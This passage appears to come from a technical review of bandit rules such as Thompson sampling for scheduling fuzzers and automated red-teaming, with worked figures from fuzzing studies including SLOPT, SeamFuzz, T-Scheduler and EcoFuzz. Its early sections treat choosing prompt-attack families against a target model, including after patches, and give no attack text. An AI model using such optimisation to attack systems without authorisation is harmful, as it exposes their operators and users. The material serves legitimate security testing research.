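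Böhme made the link to software testing in *STADS* (2018), short for software testing as species discovery. An ecologist who samples a forest finds some of its species and wants to know how many are left, and a fuzzer similarly samples inputs to discover "species", which might be program paths or bugs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how testers can borrow ecologists' estimators, including Good–Turing. If four weaknesses have each appeared exactly once in 300 random attempts, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new one is about 4/300, or 1.3%. This can help a tester decide when to stop. The estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same mix of attacks as the earlier ones, but Thompson sampling keeps changing the mix, so a tester who uses it should make a separate estimate for each attack family.

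"Rotting bandits" are a more general model of arms whose rewards fall with use. Rules for this model don't require individual weaknesses to be identified. They estimate each arm's value mainly from its most recent results, so they move away from an exhausted attack family sooner but use less data for each decision.

### When the target changes

A developer may patch the target during the test. Suppose a family of attacks had succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts when a patch stopped it from working. Its curve is Beta(41, 11), with a mean of 79%. If the tester keeps using that family, the mean will fall below 30% only after 85 more failures.

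Discounted Thompson sampling gives less weight to old results. After each attempt, the tester multiplies every family's count of successes and failures by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.95. At 0.95, the estimates depend mostly on the last 20 or so attempts, and the mean now falls below 30% after about 20 failures. A windowed version has a similar effect because it uses only the most recent results.

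Forgetting discards most of the evidence when there are many families. If the tester takes 30 families in turn, each result keeps only about a fifth of its weight by the time the tester returns to that family (0.95³⁰ = 0.21), so the tester never has more than about 1.3 attempts' worth of evidence on any of them. If the tester knows when the patch arrived, it makes more sense to keep the full record until then and shrink the counts once, treating the old results as a prior of the kind described in the last section. If the developer freezes the target for the test, no forgetting is necessary.

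### When attacks differ in cost

In the basic theory, the budget is a number of attempts, but testers have a limited amount of money or computing time. Suppose attack family A succeeds 40% of the time and costs 30 cents per attempt, while family B succeeds 15% of the time and costs 5 cents. On a budget of $20, A yields about 27 successes and B yields 60.

Budgeted bandit rules account for differences in cost by comparing success per dollar. In a simple version of Thompson sampling, the tester draws a success rate for each family as usual, divides it by the family's cost and picks the highest result. If the cost varies, for instance because some attacks lead to longer replies, the tester can estimate it from past attempts. The correction can be large. An attack that uses 24 times as much computing as another, as PIMiner did in the *AutoPI* comparison, must succeed 24 times as often to be equally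 efficient, which is impossible if the other attack succeeds more than about 4% of the time.

### When the aim is to find the worst weakness

A developer who can fix only one thing may want to know which attack family works best, and may not care how many attempts succeed during the test. That goal requires dividing the budget differently, because a rule that produces many successes yields little evidence about the next-best families.

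*Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the two aims conflict. It measures the quality of the final choice by "simple regret", the gap between the best arm and the arm the tester names as best. A rule with a better guarantee on total regret must have worse simple regret in the long run. To collect successes, the tester should let the number of tests on weak arms grow only with ln T, whereas the most reliable final choice requires the number of tests on every arm to grow in proportion to T.

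For example, suppose two attack families succeed 40% and 30% of the time and the tester has 300 attempts. With 270 attempts on the first and 30 on the second, the tester expects 117 successes, and the first family has the higher measured rate about 87% of the time. An even split lowers the expected successes to 105 but raises that chance to about 97%.

Top-two Thompson sampling moves the allocation towards the even split. The tester draws a success rate for every family and notes which family has the highest draw. Half the time, the tester uses that family. Otherwise, the tester repeats the draws until a different family comes out highest and uses that one. When the results strongly favour one family, ordinary Thompson sampling uses it almost every time, while the top-two version still spends half of the attempts on the next-strongest families. The top-two version's advantage over round-robin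 is that it spends few attempts on families that are clearly weak.

"Worst" can also mean most harmful, in which case the reward can be a harm score between 0 and 1. Agrawal and Goyal's results extend to such scores with a small change to the rule, so that a score of 0.7 counts as a success with 70% probability and as a failure otherwise.

### The case for brute force

All the rules above are meant to get more out of each test, but brute force can often run more tests in the same time. Böhme and Paul worked out when this is enough for brute force to do better, first in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* and then at greater length in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015).

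The analysis divides all possible inputs to a program into k groups. Within a group, either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any, so one test per group is enough. Random testing picks inputs without regard to their groups and takes one unit of time per test. The analysis compares it with an ideal systematic tester that never tests the same group twice, takes the groups in random order and needs c units of time per test. An input counts as covered once its group has been tested, and the aim is to cover a share x of all inputs.

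When the groups are of equal size, the break-even point takes only a few steps:

1. The systematic tester has to test xk groups, which takes xkc units of time.
2. After n random tests, the chance that a given group is still untested is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/k). Random testing has therefore covered a share of about 1 − e^(−n/k).
3. Setting this share equal to x gives n = −k ln(1 − x).
4. The two methods take the same time when xkc = −k ln(1 − x), so the break-even cost is c = −ln(1 − x) / x.

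To cover half of the inputs as quickly as random testing, the systematic tester can take at most 1.4 times as long per test. This limit rises to 2.0 at 80% coverage, 2.6 at 90% and 4.7 at 99%, regardless of the number of groups. Random testing does well at first because nearly every test lands in a new group, but later more and more of its tests land in groups it has already covered. With 100 groups and systematic tests that take twice as long (c = 2), random testing has covered 55% after 80 units of time and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units.

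Real groups differ in size. Böhme and Paul derive a general limit for x above about 63%: random testing is faster on average, whatever the program, if c exceeds roughly

1 / (ex(1 − x))

where e is 2.718. At 90% coverage this is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tester must take less than 41. At 99% it is 37. These limits are generous to the systematic tester. In simulations with 1,000 groups and four different patterns of group size, the true break-even cost at 99% was never above 7.

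The result changes if the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time and the errors are in tiny groups of inputs. In one simulation, most groups covered less than a millionth of the inputs each. Random testing found fewer than three of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many. Böhme and Paul also describe a program with a million paths, the rarest of which a random input takes once in 100 million tries. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester has an hour, the systematic method is worth using only if it takes less than about a second per test.

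They suggest combining the two methods. The tester starts with random testing and switches to the other method once the expected wait for the next discovery is longer than c. With equal groups and c = 5, the switch comes after random testing has covered 80% of the groups. In most of the simulations the combination beat both methods, and in the rest it did about as well as the better one.

No real method matches the ideal tester, because real methods sometimes test the same group twice and may slow down as the test goes on. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (2024) reports an experiment in which methods that chose tests unlike earlier ones covered more code than random testing when time was short. Given longer, random testing ran many more tests than one of the slower methods and overtook it. The opposite happens in Böhme and Paul's model, where the systematic tester takes the same time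 for every test and wins in the end. The results probably differ because comparing each new test with all the earlier ones takes longer as the number of tests grows.

Thompson sampling is not the rival in this model. The ideal tester avoids repeats but doesn't learn where errors are common, while Thompson sampling repeats itself constantly and does learn. The break-even condition for a learning rule is simpler. Suppose a round-robin attempt takes one unit of time and succeeds at an average rate p, while an attempt chosen by the learning rule takes c units and succeeds at an average rate q. In time T, round-robin gets pT successes and the learning rule gets qT/c. The learning rule therefore wins if

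c < q / p

In the ten-family case, p is 7.5% and q can't exceed 30%, so c must be below 4 however long the test lasts. The limit is lower for shorter tests, because slower attempts also leave the rule with fewer results to learn from. If the Lai–Robbins term is used as a rough estimate of the learning loss, the break-even value of c is about 1.3 for a test long enough for 400 round-robin attempts, 3.2 for 4,000 and 3.9 for 40,000.

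For a red-teaming tester, c is usually very close to 1, because the target's reply takes far longer than the choice of attack. A fuzzer that runs 500 inputs a second spends two milliseconds on each test. If a rule adds another two milliseconds for each choice, c = 2, and the rule must produce twice as many useful results per test to match one that takes almost no time to choose.

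## Fuzzing experiments: choosing how to alter an input

Mutation operators work well as arms for a bandit rule because a fuzzer has only a few dozen of them and each test usually gives a result within milliseconds. In 2018, Karamcheti and colleagues used Thompson sampling to choose AFL's operators, and their fuzzer reached more code than AFL on most of the programs they tested. Later experiments found smaller gains, which varied a lot between targets and were less clear in the number of bugs found.

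### Which operator gets the credit

The arms in the 2018 experiment were AFL's 16 operators. An altered input earned a reward of 1 if it took a new path through the program and 0 if it didn't.

A bandit rule is designed to play one arm at a time and observe that arm's reward. AFL, however, applies between 2 and 128 operators to a seed before running the program once. If the altered input reaches new code, it is unclear which operator was responsible, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

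Crediting every operator used on a successful input makes the operators look more alike than they are. Suppose one operator alone would reach new code 0.4% of the time, each of the other 15 would do so 0.1% of the time, and these chances add up when operators are combined. With four random operators per input, the good operator's recorded success rate is about 0.76% and each other operator's is about 0.46%. The good operator therefore looks only 1.7 times as useful as each of the others, instead of four times. With 32 operators per input, it would look only 1.08 times as useful.

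Karamcheti and colleagues applied exactly four operators to each input and gave all four the same credit. They chose four after two-hour trials on 75 training programs, in which AFL picked operators at random. Two or eight operators did almost as well, while one or 16 did worse and 128 did much worse.

Their fuzzer also departs from the standard rule by picking operators at random, in proportion to their sampled success rates, instead of always using the one with the highest draw. Every ten minutes it draws a new rate for each operator from that operator's beta distribution. An operator whose rate is twice that of each of the other 15 gets 2/17 of the picks, or about 12%. Standard Thompson sampling would eventually give it nearly all of them. Proportional picking keeps every operator in use, which protects the fuzzer from mistakes but limits how much it can gain from what it learns.

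The prior was Beta(1, 1000), whose mean of about 0.1% suits a task in which very few altered inputs reach new code.

### Results on 75 programs

Karamcheti and colleagues used 150 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest in automatic bug-finding run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military. People wrote the programs for the contest and documented the bugs in them. The researchers used 75 programs for training and the other 75 for testing, and ran each fuzzer on each test program for 24 hours.

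The experiments compared Thompson sampling with AFL, with a stronger version of AFL that skips the exhaustive stage, and with a fixed distribution. The fixed distribution picked each operator in proportion to how often it had helped produce a successful input on the training programs, and did not change in response to results from the program being tested.

Their main measure was relative coverage, the number of paths a fuzzer found divided by the most that any of the four found on the same program. A fuzzer that finds 800 paths where the best finds 1,000 scores 0.8. The table gives the average over the 75 programs.

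| Fuzzer | Relative coverage | Unique crashes | Programs where it found the most paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0.63 | 554 | 4 |
| AFL without the exhaustive stage | 0.84 | 780 | 14 |
| Fixed distribution | 0.87 | 766 | 5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.93 | 1,336 | 47 |

Thompson sampling found more paths than the stronger version of AFL on 52 of the 75 programs. It was already ahead after six hours, by 0.91 to 0.84. The fixed distribution gained only a third as much over AFL, so experience with other programs helped somewhat but seems to have been much less useful than learning about the target.

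### How much of the gain came from learning

Unlike AFL, the Thompson sampling fuzzer learned which operators to use and applied four of them each time. The 24-hour test did not include a fuzzer that applied four random operators, so it can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of applying four operators.

In the two-hour trials, fixing the number at four raised relative coverage from 0.82 to 0.85 without any learning. If the effect was similar in the 24-hour test, it would account for about a third of the nine-point gain. But the programs, running times and sets of fuzzers all differed, so this is only a rough guess.

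Koike, Katsura and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *SLOPT*, which avoids the credit assignment problem. Their fuzzer picks one type of operator for each input and applies it repeatedly, so any reward belongs to that operator. They first made these choices at random on ten programs, and the fuzzer reached about as much code as AFL++ does with its usual mixture of operators. They then used Thompson sampling to choose both the operator and the number of repetitions, and ran this version 30 times on each program for 24 hours.

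On each program, they scored each fuzzer by its median amount of newly covered code, as a percentage of the best fuzzer's median. Plain AFL++ averaged 92.8% and their fuzzer averaged 99.3%. Since the change to one operator type had made little difference by itself, most of this gain probably came from learning.

Koike and colleagues also rebuilt the 2018 method on AFL++, and it scored 97.6. It covered significantly more code than AFL++ on six of the ten programs and slightly but significantly less on one. The gain of about 5% is half the original gain, although AFL++ was a stronger baseline than the AFL of 2018.

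The choice of bandit rule also made a difference. On a separate set of ten programs, the fuzzer scored 98.8 with Thompson sampling, about 94 with UCB1 or either of two rules based on EXP3, and 89.4 with AFL++'s random choices. Discounted Thompson sampling, which gives less weight to old results, scored 97.9, slightly less than the ordinary version, though it ranked higher on average across the programs. Rewards change during a run because new code gets harder to find, but Koike and colleagues point out that the ordinary rule can still work if the best arm stays the same. This may be the case when every operator's success rate falls together.

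### Whether more crashes mean more bugs

The 1,336 crashes are the most striking result of the 2018 experiment, but they do not represent 1,336 separate bugs. Karamcheti and colleagues say that a single bug can produce hundreds of unique crashes, one for each path that leads to it. For example, the fuzzer in Lee, Cha and Oh's *Learning Seed-Adaptive Mutation Strategies for Greybox Fuzzing* (2023) produced an average of 21.3 crashing inputs per run on a program called grok, all from the same two bugs.

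Karamcheti and colleagues also tested their fuzzer on LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix programs with planted bugs, which are easier to count than natural ones. Each planted bug triggers only when four bytes of the input have one particular value. The researchers ran each fuzzer three times. The table compares Thompson sampling with the stronger version of AFL.

| Program | Paths, Thompson sampling | Paths, AFL | Bugs, Thompson sampling | Bugs, AFL |
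|---|---|---|---|---|
| base64 | 144 | 133 | 31 | 26 |
| md5sum | 405 | 340 | 1 | 4 |
| uniq | 75 | 87 | 0 | 1 |
| who | 106 | 372 | 106 | 201 |

Thompson sampling found more bugs only on base64, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. For the program `who`, the paper gives the same mean and error (106 ± 16) for paths and for bugs, which may be a copying mistake. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the limit of four operators caused the poor results, since reaching some code may require an input that differs from its seed in many places. They also consider LAVA-M a poor test for this kind of fuzzer, because triggering its bugs requires matching four exact bytes, which depends largely on luck.

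However, the rebuilt version did no better than AFL++ at finding bugs when Koike and colleagues ran it in 2022 on Magma, a benchmark that puts identifiable bugs into real software. It found an average of 4.5 bugs per run on the database program SQLite, compared with 3.8 for AFL++, but 9.9 on the PDF library Poppler, compared with 10.4. None of its differences from AFL++ was statistically significant. Their own fuzzer's differences from AFL++ were not significant either, which they think is unsurprising because the reward was for finding new paths, not bugs.

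Their fuzzer did find 17 bugs, including three previously unknown vulnerabilities, when they ran it for a week on 12 widely used programs. AFL++ had already tested these programs for hundreds of years of processor time, by their estimate. This suggests that learning which operators to use can expose bugs that random choice misses, though they didn't run AFL++ for the same week as a comparison.

### Different operators for different seeds

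All of these rules except the one for repetitions learn a single set of success rates for the whole program. That can be a problem if the best operator also depends on the seed.

Karamcheti and colleagues combined Thompson sampling with FairFuzz, a variant of AFL that concentrates on seeds that reach rarely executed code. In a second comparison on the 75 test programs, FairFuzz alone had a relative coverage of 0.88, Thompson sampling alone had 0.95, and the combination had 0.57. The combination also found only 245 crashes, compared with 734 for FairFuzz and 1,287 for Thompson sampling. Their explanation is that Thompson sampling had learned its success rates from all the seeds, while FairFuzz used an unusual minority of them.

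SeamFuzz, a fuzzer that Lee and colleagues built on AFL++, sorts seeds into groups and learns separately for each group which operators to use and which tenth of the input to alter. It follows what it has learned 70% of the time and picks at random otherwise. It compares seeds mainly by the code they execute and, to a lesser extent, by how many of their bits match. A seed that resembles no existing group starts a new one. In their tests, SeamFuzz formed on average about 400 groups from some 1,700 seeds.

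Splitting the results among 400 groups leaves little data for each. Lee and colleagues also found that fewer than one altered input in 100,000 typically takes a new path, so the estimated success rates are all close to zero and the choice of operators is close to random. They changed the reward in three ways to get more information from each test:

- An input also counts as a success if it executes any of the rarest 10% of the steps between blocks of code seen so far.
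- An unsuccessful input counts as a failure only if it executes more than 80% of the most common steps. SeamFuzz ignores the rest.
- The value of a success goes up by 10 every hour, because successes become harder to find.

In 20 runs of 24 hours on each of 14 large programs, SeamFuzz covered 5.6% more branches (outcomes of decisions in the code) than AFL++ and produced 56% more crashing inputs. The gain in branches was 15.9% on objdump but less than 1% on four other programs.

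Lee and colleagues also tested SeamFuzz with parts removed or changed. The table shows the average number of branches covered, summed over the nine largest programs.

| Version | Branches |
|---|---|
| AFL++ | 74,671 |
| SeamFuzz | 78,894 |
| One group for all seeds | 75,105 |
| A separate group for every seed | 75,463 |
| Only new paths and crashes count as successes, and all other inputs as failures | 74,341 |
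| Successes keep the same value all day | 74,820 |
| Successes gain 20 in value every hour instead of 10 | 74,611 |

Each of these changes removed most or all of the gain over AFL++. SeamFuzz seems to need both the groups and the special rewards, and it is very sensitive to at least one setting. Lee and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error, comparing the hourly increases on these same programs. A tester with a new target can't tune the fuzzer this way without using up the time it is meant to save, and may see a smaller gain.

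The version of SeamFuzz with one group for all seeds resembles the 2018 method, but it barely beat AFL++, while Koike and colleagues' rebuilt version of the 2018 method beat AFL++ comfortably, possibly because it kept the limit of four operators per input. Lee and colleagues describe no such limit, so SeamFuzz may have spread the credit over too many operators.

The evidence that SeamFuzz finds more bugs is again mixed. Over all 20 runs it found 99 distinct bugs, compared with 85 for AFL++ and 87 for a version of AFL++ that learns by a different method. SeamFuzz alone found 27 of the 99, but 14 of those were in Poppler. On planted bugs from Magma, SeamFuzz and AFL++ found the same 15.

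### Network servers

The newest of these experiments had the weakest results. *Adaptive Mutation Operator Scheduling in Protocol Fuzzing* (Watkins, 2026) added Thompson sampling to AFLNet, a version of AFL for testing network servers. A seed for AFLNet is a series of messages, such as a login followed by a request for a file. Some operators alter bytes within the messages, and others change the sequence, for instance by duplicating or inserting whole messages. AFLNet normally picks among 20 operators at random, and 19% of the picks are sequence operators.

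Watkins tested two learning rules, separately and together. The first used ordinary Thompson sampling to choose between two arms, byte operators and sequence operators. The second used linear Thompson sampling to choose among the sequence operators. Its only feature was the length of the seed, on the theory that duplicating messages is less useful when the seed is already long. The fuzzer no longer mixed byte and sequence operators in one input, and it applied at most four sequence operators at a time.

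AFLNet saves an input if it reaches new code or repeats familiar code a different number of times. Watkins first counted both as successes, but the share of sequence operators rose to 54% on a file server called LightFTP, probably because duplicating a message makes the server repeat its work. Watkins then rewarded only inputs that reached new code.

The final test covered five servers, with 20 runs of 24 hours for each version. Watkins tested six versions, running each combination of rules with and without a new operator that deletes a message, which gave 30 comparisons with the original AFLNet. Thompson sampling covered significantly more branches in three comparisons, all on OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, and significantly fewer in another three, all on Kamailio, a server for internet calls. The other 24 showed no clear difference. The best result on OpenSSH was a median of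 3,374.5 branches compared with 3,353 for AFLNet, a gain of 0.64%, and the worst on Kamailio was a loss of 1.9%.

Even the OpenSSH gain may have little to do with learning. In an earlier ten-run trial, Watkins still chose operators at random but applied the two types separately, with 32 sequence operators at a time. This gave a median of 3,376 branches.

One obstacle was that AFLNet ran only about 3 to 24 tests per second, because a server has to start up and exchange messages for each test. For DNSmasq, a server that looks up internet addresses, the reported speeds and success rates work out to roughly 450,000 tests and 45 rewards a day, with only one or two of those rewards coming from sequence operators. Byte operators succeeded three times as often per test, but with so few rewards the rule still chose sequence operators 9% of the time.

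The linear rule had a further problem. As the thesis prints it, the score of each operator is

score = x × w

where x is the length of the seed and w is a weight drawn for that operator. All the operators face the same seed, so x multiplies every score equally and the operator with the highest weight wins whatever the length. The rule therefore can't learn to prefer one operator for short seeds and another for long ones. Adding a separate constant to each operator's score would allow it to. Watkins did observe that the fuzzer used the delete operator somewhat more on long seeds for three of the servers, but this could have happened because both the seeds and the weights changed during the run.

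The draws were also very noisy compared with the success rates. If seeds are of similar length, the random part of a score has a standard deviation of about 0.1/√n after n uses of the operator. After 40,000 uses, roughly a day's worth on LightFTP, this standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, but the operators succeeded only about 0.01% of the time. The choice was therefore almost random, and each of the five operators got between 19.6% and 20.4% of the picks. On OpenSSH, which ran four times as fast and had larger differences between operators, the shares ranged from 17% to 23%.

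The two-armed rule did learn on Kamailio, where there were far more rewards. It cut the share of sequence operators from 19% to 3% because byte operators reached new code more often, but coverage was no better. In an earlier trial without learning, Watkins halved the share of sequence operators, and median coverage on Kamailio dropped by 4.5%. Perhaps a new series of messages is often useful only later, when a byte operator alters it and gets all the credit. Limiting the number of operators per input can't solve that problem, because the operators that should share the credit were applied to different inputs.

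## Fuzzing experiments: choosing which input to work on

Choosing among seeds is harder for a bandit rule than choosing among mutation operators, because a fuzzer has a few dozen operators but may have thousands of seeds, and it keeps adding more. Each seed also becomes less useful as the fuzzer works on it, because its altered versions increasingly repeat what earlier ones did. Several bandit rules have beaten fuzzers' usual schedules, some by a wide margin, but in the largest test of Thompson sampling, its lead over AFL++'s default schedule was tiny.

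### Counting bugs per hour

Woo, Cha and colleagues compared 26 rules for choosing what to fuzz in *Scheduling Black-Box Mutational Fuzzing* (2013). Each arm was a program paired with a seed, and the aim was to find as many different bugs as possible. In the same amount of time, one of their new rules found 1.5 times as many bugs as the rule in the Basic Fuzzing Framework, a fuzzer from the security centre CERT. CERT's rule was already a bandit algorithm, so the gain was over another learning method rather than brute force.

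*Fuzzing*, a 2018 survey by Manès, Han and colleagues, including Woo and Cha, explains how the new rule differed from CERT's. CERT's rule treated each pair's success rate as fixed, while the new rule treated it as falling as the bugs ran out and tracked how high it could still be. For example, if 3,000 tests have found nothing, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A pair that stops yielding bugs therefore loses priority, even if it did well at first.

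The new rule also measured success per unit of time, much as the budgeted rules measure it per dollar. CERT's fuzzer gave each pair a fixed number of tests, so a turn of 10,000 tests would last under two minutes for a program that runs 100 tests a second and nearly 17 minutes for one that runs 10. The new version gave each pair a fixed amount of time instead, so it could leave a slow pair sooner.

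Luo and colleagues object that bugs are too rare to be a practical reward, since a fuzzer may run for hours without finding one. Most later schedulers reward new coverage instead. Coverage can also help a tester divide time among many programs. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) tests schedulers that give more turns to programs where fuzzing has already reached a lot of code, on the theory that past coverage predicts future coverage. The final design, Boian, reached more code in total than the other schedulers.

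### T-Scheduler: pieces of code as arms

T-Scheduler (Luo et al., 2024) uses Thompson sampling to choose seeds in AFL++. Each arm is a coverage feature, usually a step from one block of the program's code to another, rather than a seed. For every feature the fuzzer has reached, AFL++ already stores one favoured seed that reaches it, chosen for being small and quick to run. When T-Scheduler picks a feature, the fuzzer works on that feature's favoured seed. The number of arms therefore depends on the size of the coverage map and doesn't change as the fuzzer collects more seeds.

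Each feature has its own α and β, both starting at 1. After a test, T-Scheduler updates every feature the input reached. It adds 1 to each α if the input did something new and 1 to each β if it didn't. One test can therefore update thousands of arms at once, whereas a standard bandit rule updates only the arm it played.

Luo and colleagues expected plain Thompson sampling to keep returning to the same few seeds and to neglect code that the fuzzer rarely reached. They therefore multiplied each feature's usual draw, θ, by a second draw, ψ:

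θ from Beta(α, β) and ψ from Beta(α + β, α²)

The fuzzer picks the feature with the highest product. The second draw has an average of

(α + β) / (α² + α + β)

This is close to 1 when a feature has far fewer successes than failures, so the usual success rate determines the choice. It falls to about 1/α when successes dominate, which penalizes the feature heavily.

The example is a short function that takes two numbers. It reaches an outer line if the first number is above 10, an inner line if the first number is above 20, and a line with a bug if the second number is also above 10. After six test inputs, the outer line has α = 4 and β = 2, the inner line has 3 and 2, and the line with the bug has 2 and 1. Plain Thompson sampling gives the outer line and the line with the bug the same average draw, 67%. With the correction, the averages are 18% for the outer line, 21% for the inner line and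 29% for the line with the bug, so the fuzzer tends to favour the code it reached most recently.

Multiplying the two averages shows how far the correction departs from ordinary Thompson sampling. A feature's average score becomes

α / (α² + α + β)

For a given number of failures, this rises with α only until α equals the square root of β, and then falls. With β = 100, the score is 1.0% at α = 1, 4.8% at α = 10 and 1.9% at α = 50. Under the ordinary rule, the feature with α = 50 would have the highest average draw of the three, at 33%. So beyond a certain point, each further success makes the corrected rule less likely to choose a feature. That may be sensible when code runs out of surprises, but it means that the regret guarantees for Thompson sampling no longer apply. (They were already doubtful here, because they assume fixed success rates.)

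### The test on 35 programs

Luo and colleagues compared three versions of T-Scheduler with 11 other schedulers on 35 programs. The first version had no correction, the second used the average of ψ, and the third drew ψ at random. They ran each fuzzer ten times on each program, for 72 hours per run. The experiment took more than 35 years of processor time.

Eight of the rivals were schedules built into AFL++. EXPLOIT, the schedule of the original AFL, scores a seed by how much code it covers, how fast it runs, how many rounds of alteration produced it and how late in the run the fuzzer found it. FAST, the AFL++ default at the time, also accounts for how often the fuzzer has already chosen the seed and how common its path is. COE skips seeds on paths that come up more often than average. The other three rivals were separate fuzzers, K-Scheduler, TortoiseFuzz and AFL-HIER. The experiment had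 no scheduler that picked seeds at random or gave them equal shares, so it can't show how much any of these methods improves on brute force.

The researchers tested bug finding on 16 programs from Magma, the benchmark of identifiable bugs in real software, and coverage on 19 programs from another benchmark, FuzzBench. The table shows the main results. A bug that a fuzzer found in seven of its ten runs counts seven times in the first column and once in the second. The third column is the number of programs on which a scheduler had the best coverage or tied for it, and the last is the time the scheduler spent choosing seeds in a 24-hour run.

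| Scheduler | Bug finds, all runs | Different bugs | Best coverage (of 19) | Seconds spent choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Scheduler, random correction | 477 | 65 | 5 | 4,444 |
| T-Scheduler, average correction | 468 | 63 | 5 | 2,419 |
| T-Scheduler, no correction | 468 | 62 | 13 | 2,488 |
| FAST | 472 | 63 | 5 | 85 |
| MMOPT (favours new seeds) | 471 | 63 | 6 | 56 |
| COE | 459 | 65 | 16 | 49 |
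| EXPLOIT | 441 | 59 | 5 | 49 |
| TortoiseFuzz | 238 | 29 | – | – |
| K-Scheduler | 176 | 24 | – | – |
| AFL-HIER | – | – | 3 | 208 |

Luo and colleagues report that the version with the random correction led or tied on four of their five measures of bug-finding. It led alone only in total finds, averaging 47.7 bugs per round of 16 programs, compared with 47.2 for FAST. It tied with COE on the number of different bugs found, and with another AFL++ schedule on how often it was the fastest to find a bug. Its gain over AFL's original schedule was larger, at 8%.

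T-Scheduler's big margins over TortoiseFuzz and K-Scheduler come partly from factors other than how it chooses inputs. It runs on AFL++ and benefits from that fuzzer's other improvements, while the other two extend the older AFL. Speed also contributed to the margins. On the database program SQLite, TortoiseFuzz ran only 58 inputs a second and found no bugs, while T-Scheduler ran more than 450.

### Where simpler schedules did better

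The totals are nearly tied, but results on individual programs differ widely. On the image library libpng, the corrected Thompson rule had 18 finds in ten runs, compared with 29 for FAST and 30 for AFL's original schedule. Almost the whole gap comes from one bug. FAST found it in about five minutes on average, but no version of T-Scheduler found it in any of its ten 72-hour runs. FAST also did better on SQLite, by 50 to 43. On a program that converts PDF files to images, COE and MMOPT each had 46 finds and T-Scheduler had 37.

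T-Scheduler did much better on a part of the programming language PHP that reads photo data, with 30 finds to FAST's 19. It took 2.9 hours on average to find one bug there, compared with 70 hours for FAST (counting 72 hours for a run that never found it). K-Scheduler had the fewest finds but was the quickest to find one bug in the image library libtiff, taking 3.3 hours compared with 34 for the corrected Thompson rule. K-Scheduler gives priority to seeds near parts of the program that lead to a lot of other code, and the faulty function happened to be in one of those parts.

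A tester can't tell in advance which kind of program the next one will be, so running two different schedules may be a better use of a long test than running only the one with the slightly higher average. FAST and the corrected Thompson rule together found 72 different bugs, compared with 63 and 65 separately, but running both took twice as much processor time.

### What the correction changed

The three versions differ only in the correction, so comparing them shows its effect. Replacing FAST with uncorrected Thompson sampling improved coverage but lowered the number of different bugs from 63 to 62. Adding the random correction raised the bug count to 65 but lowered the number of programs with the best coverage from 13 to 5.

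This fits how each version works. Plain Thompson sampling optimizes only for new coverage, and it did well on that, reaching more code than most of its rivals. That result is harder to reconcile with the worry that it would get stuck on the same few seeds. The corrected rule gives up some coverage to spend more time on rarely reached code. After 45 hours it found nine bugs that FAST missed in all ten runs, though FAST found seven that it missed. The corrected rule's extra bugs mostly came late, so a 24-hour test, the usual length in the experiments on mutation operators, might have shown no advantage in bugs.

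Three of the nine bugs were in functions that FAST had run many times. FAST reduces its effort on common paths, while T-Scheduler keeps using them if they have recently led to something new. The versions differ by only a handful of bugs, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is luck.

COE, which did no learning of this kind, was the best scheduler on coverage, ranking first or tying for first on 16 of the 19 programs. On curl, a program for transferring files, it covered 19,375 units of code, while all three Thompson versions covered about 16,800. The uncorrected Thompson rule had its clearest win on PHP, where it covered 44,737 units to COE's 42,961. The uncorrected rule also tied with COE on how quickly coverage grew, as opposed to final coverage.

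### What the choosing cost

The corrected rule spent 74 minutes of each 24-hour run choosing seeds, compared with a minute and a half for FAST. Each time the corrected rule chooses a seed, it makes two random draws for every feature in the coverage map. The time per choice doesn't grow during a run, because the map stays the same size.

By the earlier break-even argument, a scheduler that loses 5% of the day needs each remaining test to be about 5% more productive. But choosing slow seeds can reduce the number of tests far more than a slow method of choosing does, because some seeds take much longer to run than others. FAST averaged 210 inputs a second across the FuzzBench programs, while the corrected Thompson rule averaged 94. The other AFL++ schedules ran between 59 and 100, although they spent only about a minute choosing. Two fast programs, libpng and zlib, account for much of FAST's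 high average.

Luo and colleagues single out AFL-HIER, another learning scheduler, as a warning about overhead. It groups seeds in a tree by several measures of coverage, from coarse to fine, and runs a bandit rule on the tree. They report that it had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s scheduler without improving the results. In their measurements, it took 208 seconds a day to choose seeds, compared with 85 for FAST.

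The doubling is real, but it is unlikely to explain AFL-HIER's poor results. T-Scheduler spent 21 times as long as AFL-HIER choosing inputs. AFL-HIER also ran 85 inputs a second, the same as COE, which had the best coverage. A likelier cause is that AFL-HIER also builds on the older AFL. But on lcms, a colour-management library, AFL-HIER covered 67% more code than the next best scheduler.

### EcoFuzz: seeds that wear out

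EcoFuzz and SyzVegas treat each seed as an arm and do not assume that success rates are fixed. Both model the choice of seed as an adversarial bandit problem, in which rewards may change in any way. EXP3, described earlier, is the standard rule for this problem.

Yue, Wang and colleagues point out in *EcoFuzz* (2020) that fuzzing breaks two assumptions of the classic bandit problem. Whenever a seed leads to a new path, the fuzzer gains another seed, which adds an arm, and has one fewer path left to find, which lowers the chance of success.

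EcoFuzz deals with this by alternating between two modes. It first tries every seed it has not yet worked on. It then goes back to the seeds with the highest estimated chance of reaching a new path. The estimate is higher when fewer of a seed's altered versions follow the seed's own path. If 950 of 1,000 altered versions of seed A follow A's path, but only 400 of 1,000 altered versions of seed B follow B's path, B is more promising. As soon as the fuzzer finds a new path, it has a new seed to try and returns to the first mode.

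EcoFuzz also sets how many tests each seed gets. AFL often runs far more tests on a seed than needed, especially when the seed's altered versions keep taking the same common paths. EcoFuzz starts with the average number of tests it has taken so far to find a new path, and increases the number from there. It doesn't draw from a posterior in any of these steps, so it explores by a fixed plan rather than by random draws, as Thompson sampling would.

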